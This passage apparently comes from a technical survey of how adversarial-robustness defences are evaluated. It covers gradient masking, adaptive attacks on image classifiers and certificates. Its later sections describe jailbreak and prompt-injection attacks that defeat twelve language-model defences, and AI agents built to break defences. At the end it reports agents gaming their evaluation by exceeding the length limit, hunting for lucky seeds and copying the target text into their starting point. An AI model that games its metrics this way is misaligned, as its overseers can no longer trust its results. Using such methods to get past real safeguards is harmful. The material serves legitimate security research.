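| Both attacks together | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 30% |

Each attack breaks four of the ten images, but only image 4 is broken by both, so together they break seven and leave 30%. Reporting the lower of the two scores would give 60%, twice the share that survived both attacks. When two attacks each leave 60%, anywhere from 20% to 60% could survive both, and you can't work out the exact figure from the averages alone.

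Running more attacks helps only if they fail for different reasons. Sabre's designers ran five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, and told Carlini they took "adaptive attack" to mean the most suitable attack for each sample. But the wrapper was part of the defence code, so all their gradient attacks followed the same poor direction, and choosing the best one for each image could not correct this.

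When a defence is random, each extra attack also gives the model another chance to misclassify the image by luck. To control for this, the evaluator can save the final image from each attack and score it on fresh random draws, using a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority of ten draws. Scoring the unaltered image the same way, with the same number of tries, shows how many of the errors would have happened without an attack.

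## Signs of a masked gradient, and their limits

An evaluator who has run several attacks on a model can also compare their scores. Some attackers have strictly more freedom than others and should do at least as much damage. If they do less, their search has missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues listed five such results as signs of a masked gradient.

### Five results that point to a failed search

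A single-step attack should not lower a model's accuracy more than an iterative attack such as PGD. PGD could take the same single step and stop, so extra steps should only help. If they don't, PGD has probably got stuck. On a model with a usable gradient, PGD leaves clearly lower accuracy than the single step does.

Query and transfer attacks should not beat white-box attacks. An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them and send queries instead, so having the weights can't make the best available attack weaker. When the gradient isn't masked, the gradient attack does better. For example, PGD beat zero-order PGD on the ResNets with ordinary adversarial training.

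With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to 0%, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. At ε = 0.5, half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. The model gives only one answer for that image, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%.

Random sampling should not find errors where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. That many samples have a 95% chance of hitting an adversarial region only if it fills at least 1/33,000 of the permitted range, and most are far smaller. If sampling does find errors, they are common enough that a working gradient attack should have found them easily.

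Finally, accuracy should fall substantially when the attack's budget grows substantially. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so accuracy under the best attack can never rise with the budget. A flat curve suggests the attack isn't using the larger budget.

### Ballot classifiers with no defence

Three of these signs appear in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, in networks that had no defence. The networks classify small greyscale images of the oval beside a candidate's name as filled or empty. The researchers trained one version of each network on clearly empty and clearly filled ovals, and another on those plus artificial borderline marks. They then attacked 500 filled and 500 empty ovals. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20, in per cent.

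| Training images | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Single step | 72.1 | 75.1 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 48.0 |
| With borderline marks | PGD | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| With borderline marks | APGD | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With borderline marks | APGD, repaired loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
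| Clear ovals only | Single step | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Clear ovals only | PGD or APGD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear ovals only | APGD, repaired loss | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn an empty oval into a solid black one, yet PGD still leaves accuracy at 16.6%, the same as at every smaller budget. Under APGD, the same network's accuracy rises as the budget grows. On the network trained only on clear ovals, a single-step attack reduces accuracy to 0%, while the iterative attacks change no answers. Under APGD, a VGG-16's accuracy falls to 0% at 64/255 but recovers to 45.3% at 255/255, although every image that fooled it at the smaller budget is still available to the attacker.

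The cause is the overconfidence that also affects binary networks. For one filled oval, the ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.2 for "filled" and −48.6 for "empty". The softmax turns these into a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ for "empty". That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store accurately, and it came out as zero, so the gradient was zero too. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still produced a gradient.

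The researchers fixed the attack by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two raw scores. This difference has a slope of 1 or −1 with respect to each score, however confident the network is. It is the numerator of AutoAttack's difference-of-logits-ratio loss, without the denominator, which needs at least three classes. With this loss, APGD reduced accuracy to 0% at 255/255 on all six designs they tested, and accuracy no longer rose with the budget.

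One detail remains unclear. In a separate run on the network trained only on clear ovals, the gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 ovals, so the single-step attack should have had no direction to follow either.

A warning sign can show that an attack's search failed, but only a better attack can show whether the failure matters at a realistic budget. Both versions of the ResNet-20 had impossible scores at 255/255, which correctly indicated that the search had failed. At 4/255, the repaired attack reduced one version's score from 16.8% to 0% but left the other's at 100%.

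### Noise that passes all five tests

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every masked gradient, but later designers treated it as a checklist. They argued that if a defence showed none of the five signs, its robustness must come from something other than masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that use the list this way and gives a counterexample.

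Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds new random noise inside the network on every run. Training adjusts the strength of the noise along with the weights. Its designers had reported that it passed all five tests. Popovic and colleagues put the noise in a ResNet-50, trained it adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, and ran ten steps of PGD from five starting points at ε = 4/255. They then repeated the attack with EOT, using 25 random draws per step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

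| Noise | Clean | Single step | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 61.7 | 50.9 | not needed |
| In the weights, one strength per layer | 82.0 | 71.2 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| In the weights, one strength per weight | 79.8 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 48.0 |
| In the layers' outputs, one strength per layer | 82.1 | 67.3 | 55.1 | 42.6 |

Under plain PGD, noise in the weights seems to add about ten percentage points or more to accuracy. With EOT, all three noisy networks do worse than the one without noise. The result is similar but smaller on DeiT-S, a vision Transformer tested on all 1,000 classes. One version of the noise raises its accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 31.1%, but EOT lowers that to 25.9%.

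Such a network passes because noise makes each gradient less accurate but leaves it pointing roughly the right way, so more steps and a larger budget still help. PGD beats the single-step attack by about ten points with or without the noise. The five signs appear when the search fails outright, and here the noise only made it less efficient.

Popovic and colleagues take most of the checklist results from the designers' report. Their own figures confirm only that PGD beats the single-step attack. Their evidence that the noise does harm is also weaker than their evidence that it doesn't help. The attack with EOT computes 25 times as many gradients as the attack on the plain network, whose accuracy might also fall by a point or two under a longer search. Still, the noisy networks may be less robust. Their higher clean accuracy suggests that the noise also weakened the attack used in adversarial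 training, so they learned less from it.

Other masked models pass individual tests. PGD beat Square on the fully binary ResNet-18, as it normally does, even though the model's gradient was masked. Boytsov and colleagues' front end fails the query test badly, but choosing randomly among three such models hides most of the failure.

### Dummy classes and a loss with the wrong target

Comparing attacks helps little if they all optimise for the same wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence called DUCAT, which gives every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. The network is trained to classify clean cat images as "cat" and adversarial ones as "dummy cat". The trained model reports "cat" whenever it picks "dummy cat", so an attacker gains nothing by pushing a cat image into the dummy class.

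Suppose a network with two real classes gives these scores to a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Dummy dog | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | cat |
| After a standard attack | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | cat |

A standard attack tries to make the true class lose to any other class:

z_cat − (highest other score) < 0

This margin has gone from 1 to −3, which looks like a success. But the model answers "dog" only if a dog score beats *both* cat scores:

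max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) − max(z_dog, z_dummy dog) < 0

This margin rose from 3 to 4, so the attack moved the image further from a real error. Cross-entropy loss has the same problem because it pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its current probability. With the starting scores, 84% of that push goes to "dummy cat".

The gradient is accurate here, but it is the gradient of the wrong loss. Square uses no gradients, but it has no advantage because it also tries to push the true class's score below that of any other class.

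The attack fitted to the defence uses two cross-entropy losses, one that treats "cat" as the true class and one that treats "dummy cat" as the true class. The first gets the weight

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_cat − z_dummy cat)))

and the second gets 1 − α. The attack therefore concentrates on whichever of the pair is ahead, and shifts to the other as the scores change. The constant c sets how abruptly it shifts. A moderate value worked better than an almost instant switch. The attack also divides the scores by the gap between the top two, which prevents the overconfidence problem found in the ballot networks.

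On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defended network had 60.64% accuracy under PGD and 56.80% under AutoAttack. The fitted attack reduced it to 35.60% in 100 steps, and to 26.42% in 1,000 steps when it also aimed at particular wrong classes. (The paper's main results list 58.61% for AutoAttack and 29.52% for the longer fitted attack, also a gap of about 30 points.) AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than PGD did, as expected, so comparing those two scores would have raised no suspicion.

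The size of the error depended on which adversarial training method the defence used. With MART, one alternative method, accuracy was 50.18% under AutoAttack and 39.83% under the longer fitted attack.

An evaluator could also merge each pair before attacking by giving every real class the higher of its two scores. All of AutoAttack's losses would then have the right target. Merging might not fully match Yu and colleagues' attack, which weakened when it used an abrupt switch, but it would be a simple first check.

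### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

The warning signs are plain in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), which presents the disrupted gradient as a form of protection. The researchers trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network draws a class at random. Half the draws favour the classes it rates as likely, and the other half are made without regard to its predictions, to encourage exploration. Training raises the probability of the drawn class if it was correct.

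In one experiment, a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 reduced the accuracy of a six-layer CIFAR-10 network to 5.00% after ordinary supervised training and to 55.77% after reinforcement learning. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change, √(sum of squared changes), rather than the largest single change. But adversarial images made on the supervised network reduced the accuracy of the network trained by reinforcement learning to 8.29%. Raising the budget of the direct attack on that network 28-fold, from 0.25 to 7.0, also made surprisingly little difference, lowering its accuracy only from 74.98% to 55.77%.

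Zou and colleagues conclude from the transfer result that adversarial images still exist but are harder to find. They count this as a practical benefit because many evaluators and attackers rely on PGD. Their measurements show that PGD worked poorly. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions on the supervised network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but slightly opposed each other on the other network, at about −0.2.

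Their own figures show how little the 55.77% means. They also ran PGD with the usual limit on each value, at 16/255, and accuracy fell to 4.18%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the ℓ2 length of any such change is at most

16/255 × √3072 ≈ 3.48

All those adversarial images are therefore also within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5, where accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 65.52%. The true accuracy at 3.5 is at most about 4%, and at 7.0 it cannot be higher. This is the larger-budget test applied across two measures of distance.

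Zou and colleagues explain the contrast differently. They say PGD with a limit on each value uses only the gradient's signs and so discards its size, which reinforcement learning had disrupted. But their ℓ2 attack divides the gradient by its length, which also discards its size. The code for that division is worth checking, because programmers often put a floor under the length to avoid dividing by zero. A gradient shorter than the floor would then produce steps that are far too short in the ℓ2 attack, but not in an attack that uses only signs.

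The case for combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training is stronger. The network trained with both kept 32.41% accuracy after all four AutoAttack attacks, compared with 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. (The paper gives the AutoAttack budget as 7.0, but the results closely match those of PGD at 8/255 per value.) Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning and supervised learning were almost level, at 11.96% and 11.60%.

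Some of the 13-point lead could come from longer training. The reinforcement-learning schedule ran for 2,000 epochs and the supervised one for 100, so the reinforcement-learning network may have been trained on many more adversarial images. The lead might also shrink under a better attack. In the ℓ2 tests, the combined network's accuracy was 48.63% under PGD but 22.56% on images transferred from a supervised, adversarially trained network.

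Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run an attack designed for these models. A good candidate would be to train a supervised network to copy the target's outputs, attack the copy at 8/255, and combine the results with AutoAttack's.

### A spiking detector on which transfer attacks fail

Kang and Baek (2026), by contrast, argue in *Fluently Lying* that the gradients of their model are not masked. They attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking network that draws boxes around objects in photographs and labels them. In these attacks, they tried to lower the total confidence of all the boxes. The network's accuracy score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the boxes have the right positions and labels.

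| Attack | Budget | Drop in number of boxes | Drop in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

At 8/255, ten steps of PGD cut EMS-YOLO's score from 0.528 to 0.042 but left most of its boxes in place, nearly all of them wrong. The other three spiking detectors tested lost most of their boxes. Kang and Baek call the EMS-YOLO result a new kind of failure, dangerous because a monitor that counts boxes would miss it. They note that it resembles a masked gradient, since the weaker attack reduced accuracy slightly more than the stronger one, but they give three reasons for rejecting that explanation.

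The main reason given against gradient masking in EMS-YOLO is that transfer attacks between it and other detectors fail in both directions. If its gradient were masked, a transferred attack would typically beat a white-box one. This result removes one warning sign, but a transfer attack can also fail because the two models are too different.

The score used for these tests is also a poor measure of harm. It is the percentage drop in accuracy minus the percentage drop in boxes, so it is near zero both when an attack does nothing and when it eliminates all accuracy and boxes. An ordinary detector that lost 99.6% of its boxes scored −3.7. So the reported transfer scores, about zero in one direction and −13 or lower in the other, don't show that the transferred images were harmless.

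A second argument comes from an attack that also tries to disturb the neurons' membrane potentials. It increased EMS-YOLO's accuracy loss by 2.4 percentage points and had almost no effect on the other spiking detectors. Kang and Baek reason that an uninformative gradient could not produce such a selective effect. But 2.4% of the original score is about 0.013, and the score on clean images varied by up to 0.03 between runs. The other detectors had already lost over 90% of their accuracy, which left little room for a further drop.

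Their third argument is that more steps remove more boxes. This is good evidence that the gradient carries some information, and the collapse in accuracy is even better evidence. But the gain from more steps also shows that ten steps were too few. The attack removed 75.4% of the boxes at 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, where it could have reused the same images. The attack was lowering total confidence, which isn't identical to the box count, but a gap this large suggests that the search was unfinished. The surviving boxes may therefore be due to the short attack as much as to the detector.

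Masking can't be adding much to the score at 8/255, where little accuracy is left. At 2/255, where the detector kept about 41% of its original score, a better attack might find considerably more errors. Kang and Baek leave query attacks and the full AutoAttack package to future work. A query attack at 2/255 would test the remaining accuracy without using the gradient. At 8/255, a longer PGD attack starting from the 2/255 images, which have already lost most of their boxes, would show whether the boxes still survive.

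## Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

The noisy networks of Popovic and colleagues passed every test on a fixed list and still weren't robust. A better test is to study the defence and build an attack specifically for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues set the standard for this work in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They took thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them using only existing techniques.

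Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks themselves. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences whose designers did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Their case notes list three of the thirteen with no adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" is a slight overstatement. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers encouraged this by presenting only the final, successful attack, so they also describe their wrong guesses and failed attempts. They chose the defences before testing them and reported every result. The designers of twelve of the thirteen confirmed the findings.

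### How to design the attack

Their method comes down to five steps:

1. List the components of the defence, using both the paper and the code.
2. Work out what each component does to the loss and its gradient, and which components the defence really depends on.
3. Choose an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to a real error.
4. Run ordinary gradient descent on that objective, adding as little as possible.
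5. If the attack fails, find out why, change it and try again.

The second step can greatly simplify the attack. One defence ran each image through several random models, combined four loss terms into a score for each class, and rejected images with unusual scores. Its designers attacked the whole defence at once and failed even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the scores. They attacked that term alone, imitated the scores of clean images to avoid rejection, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

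They call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence that lacked such a test, asymmetrical adversarial training, has a detector for each class and outputs the class with the highest detector score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 4 on the "cat" detector and 3 on the "dog" detector. If the attack raises both scores by 10, its objective goes from 3 to 13, but the model still answers "cat". Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class t and maximised

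h_t(x) − (highest score among the other classes)

where h_t is the detector for class t. In the example, this stays at −1 until "dog" gains on "cat". They tried every wrong class as the target, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 fell from 55% to 37%.

The last step often turns up ordinary mistakes. One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another, which shouldn't mask the gradient. Its designers had run ten small PGD steps, too few for the attack to finish. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01:

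| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Unlike PGD, this attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the class boundary towards the original image. The defence's designers had also run several attacks, but most were close variants of PGD and failed for the same reason.

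Tramèr and colleagues recommend the BPDA shortcut only as a last resort, for functions that are already almost differentiable. One defence rejected an image if random noise changed its class, or if gradient descent needed too many steps to change it. To test the defence, its designers combined four loss terms and used BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues dropped the combined loss. They made an adversarial image that the model classified with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to below 1%.

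### ME-Net

ME-Net deletes random pixels from an image, rebuilds the image, and passes it to a classifier trained on rebuilt images. The rebuilding step, matrix estimation, treats the image as a table with gaps and fills them by assuming that the table has a simple overall structure.

The defence closely resembles the image transformations that BPDA had broken in 2018, but its designers had tested it thoroughly. Their main white-box attack used BPDA, replacing the whole front end with the identity. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack with 200 steps at ε = 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it left the standard model with 35% accuracy and an adversarially trained version with 50%.

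They then looked for weaknesses in that attack. It computed each gradient for one random set of deleted pixels, although the next run would delete a different set. The designers had restarted the attack from several random points, but every restart had the same problem. The attack also used a substitute for the whole front end, although only matrix estimation needs one. The deletion step has an ordinary derivative, because it multiplies each deleted pixel's value by zero and each kept pixel's value by one.

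Averaging the gradient over 40 of ME-Net's random deletions at each step of the attack reduced accuracy to 15% for the standard model and 32% for the adversarially trained one. The same classifier design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the designers had trained the model against their own attack, which did not average the gradient and was too weak to find the most damaging changes.

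The other idea was to use the exact derivative for the deletion and the identity only for matrix estimation. That attack did slightly worse than the one that used the identity throughout. It had seemed promising because Tramèr and colleagues found that matrix estimation barely filled the gaps, so the front end's output was roughly the image with holes in it and not close to the original. The attack may have done worse because the exact derivative is zero for every deleted pixel, so each random draw gives the attacker information about only some of the pixels.

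To find out why accuracy had stopped falling at 15%, they removed the front end and attacked the classifier directly, but couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on images with missing pixels had apparently made the classifier itself somewhat robust, so a better attack on the full model would probably lower accuracy only a little further.

### EMPIR

EMPIR combines three networks and outputs the class that most of them choose. In the CIFAR-10 version, one network has full precision, one has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one has 2-bit weights and activations. The designers hoped that networks with different precisions would not share weaknesses.

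There are two places where the gradient can get lost. The low-precision networks round their activations, and the majority vote counts hard choices, so a small change in one network's confidence doesn't affect the result. The designers reported no explicit adaptive attack, but their code did include a BPDA-style substitute for the rounding. Tramèr and colleagues therefore concentrated on passing the gradient through the whole ensemble. They replaced the vote with the average of the three networks' probabilities,

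(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

and ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average.

This objective isn't consistent. Suppose two networks give "cat" 45% and "dog" 55%, and the third gives "cat" 95% and "dog" 5%. "Dog" wins the vote by two to one, so the attack has succeeded, but the average still favours "cat" at about 62%. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this flaw and decided to try the simple version before working on a better one.

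With 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% after 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, a budget more than three times as large. Since a larger budget can't make the best attack weaker, the true accuracy at 0.1 is at most about 1.5%. The extra steps may account for some of the difference between the two results.

### One success outweighs many failures

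In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that not even one attack works. Random testing is not enough to show this. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Rounding, for example, can stop PGD without making the network robust. Testing a defence against a long list of known attacks is therefore only a sanity check, even if some of those attacks were adaptive when other researchers first used them.

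An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the threat model that the designers stated, and only for the version tested. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas behind the thirteen defences may still improve robustness.

A defender can fairly object that adaptive testing takes a lot of computation and is never complete. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the output jumps as the input changes. To estimate a usable gradient, Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 small perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million runs of the model per image. This lowered accuracy from 50% to 0.16%. They didn't test the adversarially trained version of ME-Net with a slower rebuilding method, because training it would have taken about ten processor-years. Designers also can't run attacks that don't exist yet. The boundary attack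 that finally defeated the ensemble of disagreeing networks came out after that defence.

Evaluators can at least show how much further accuracy falls when they strengthen the attack. For asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and used ten random restarts, and accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. They stopped because of this result and because both the defence and the attack were simple. The simplicity matters because an attack with the wrong objective can also stop improving. Against DUCAT's dummy classes, for example, extra steps on a standard loss would mostly have pushed images further into the dummy class.

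In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of language-model defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put no limit on the attacker's computing power. They argue that a defence usually isn't secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. Breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has, and a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

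Evaluators can also measure how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks language models by the price of getting past their safeguards. FAR.AI's testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against the attacks they tried. A FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, uses the time an attack takes instead, which it describes as a rough measure. Evaluators who measure price can stop testing once an attack costs more than it's worth. But somebody may later find a cheaper attack, so the measured price is only an upper bound on the true one, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

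### Adversarial training and mathematical certificates

Adversarial training trains a network on attacks against itself, and its results have lasted better than those of most other defences. In 2018, an adversarially trained model kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The top RobustBench entry in April 2026, also adversarially trained, kept 73.71%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them. But the models have usable gradients, so there is less reason to expect a large drop.

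The protection from adversarial training depends on the attack used, as ME-Net showed when trained this way, and may not extend to other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

A certificate proves that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer. The proof doesn't depend on any attack, so a masked gradient can't inflate it. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing one of the main methods, randomised smoothing. It works like this:

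1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy, and output the most common class.
3. Use the counts to find a probability p that the winning class almost certainly reaches or exceeds.

If p is above one half, no change whose overall (ℓ2) length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed model's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the evaluator sets in advance, because p comes from a sample.

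An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.58 does not cover every change allowed by the usual limit of 8/255 per value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. A radius of 0.58 covers every change of up to about 2.7/255 per value. Covering 8/255 with the same p would require a σ of about 0.75, and noise that strong on a scale from 0 to 1 would obscure most of the picture. A larger σ extends the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy copies.

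Certificates can be tight on easier tasks, as with the certified digit classifier Croce and Hein cite. But a proof applies only to the measure of distance it uses, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to stickers or rotations unless it also covers those changes.

### Query attackers can adapt too

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still adapt to a defence. *Dashed Line Defense* shows this on AAA, a defence that changes the scores after the model has chosen a class. AAA is designed to mislead attacks like Square, which keep a change to the input only if it lowers the true class's lead.

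When the true lead is between 0 and 6, the linear version of AAA reports 6 minus that lead, so the reported lead rises as the true lead falls. If a new patch lowers the true lead from 4 to 3, the reported lead rises from 2 to 3, and Square rejects the patch. In a later version, AAA-sine, the reported lead rises with the true lead over some ranges and falls over others, so attackers can't simply search in the opposite direction.

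The new defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), cuts the range of leads into narrow strips that alternate between right-way and wrong-way scores. The adaptive attack starts by looking for lower scores, then switches between accepting higher and lower ones each time it gets stuck. The table shows one ImageNet classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after up to 2,500 queries per image at ε = 0.05, on 1,000 images that it classified correctly before the attack.

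| Version of Square | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| Switches direction | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| Accepts some worse changes at a fixed rate | 32.4 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Accepts worse changes less and less often | 61.5 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

An attacker who switches direction cuts AAA-linear's accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% without learning anything about the model's weights. DLD does much better, and its lowest accuracy is 66.3%. The paper treats this as the result when both sides play their best, but the attacker had only four tactics. The tactic that produced the 66.3% is also a poor attack in general, since it left the *undefended* model at 61.5%. DLD doesn't change the model's answers, so an attacker who uses only the final labels can ignore it, as the paper acknowledges.

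### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two related kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful answers that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Defences against these attacks have the same problem as image defences, but it is harder to search for attacks in text. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable in this setting.

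Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning that trains a language model to write better attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. The automated attacks repeatedly propose inputs, score them and use the results to choose the next ones. For each of twelve published defences, they picked the method they expected to work best. The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack.

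| How the defence works | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
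| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Uses a hidden check | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence has its own benchmark. Data Sentinel's figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as without a defence.

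MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how this defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description of it.

Human attackers succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The human result combines many people's attempts, so a typical person would not necessarily beat the search. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that normally score such tests can be fooled too. They still see some use for filters, which are easy to add and stop careless attackers.

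More recent evaluations of AI agents include adaptive attacks, usually with a limit on the number of attempts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, with up to ten rounds of queries. *RATION* (2026) allows up to 200 runs per task against its own defence. It doesn't adapt those attacks to the rival defences, so it warns that the rivals may look stronger than they are. The more common bias favours the designers' own defence, because they test it less severely than an outsider would.

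### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could evaluate every defence. They were referring to fixed packages such as AutoAttack, which only partly broke two of the four defences that both studies tested. An AI agent can read a defence's paper, inspect its code and write a new attack, so it could in principle follow the same five steps as a person.

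Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether an AI agent can produce adversarial images against a defence, given its description and code. They searched over 600,000 research papers and found 211 distinct image defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to break them.

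The table combines scores from the first version, in March 2025, with those that Carlini and colleagues published that July.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Best agent on real defences, March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents, July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Skill on clean teaching code was therefore a poor guide to skill on messy research code. During training, the models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences, but this probably didn't help much, because giving an agent the attack paper barely improved its score in the first version. Agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, so 37% is probably well below what they can do now.

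*Claudini* (2026) used agents to search for better algorithms for attacking language models. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and their results. It then repeatedly wrote a new method, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and studied the result, with little human involvement.

One target was a safety filter from OpenAI. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method got past the filter 48% of the time, compared with 75% and 80% for the best new methods from two separate runs. In another experiment, the agent developed a method by forcing small, unrelated models to output random text. That method succeeded 100% of the time against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

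Most of the gains came from combining and tuning known ideas. The best method from the practice runs combines a smooth relaxation of the token choice with a technique that scales down part of the gradient during backpropagation, similar to the Skip Gradient Method for images. A variant with a straight-through estimator had a loss of 11.9, compared with 0.12, though the agent tried it only once. Without the library of earlier methods, Opus 4.6's best loss was 2.12.

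The agents also looked for ways to cheat. When one ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the attack text beyond the limit and searched for lucky random seeds. Its training score improved, but tests on unseen targets exposed the trick by showing no improvement. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, found that it could copy the whole target text into its starting point. The researchers excluded this trick from the main comparison.

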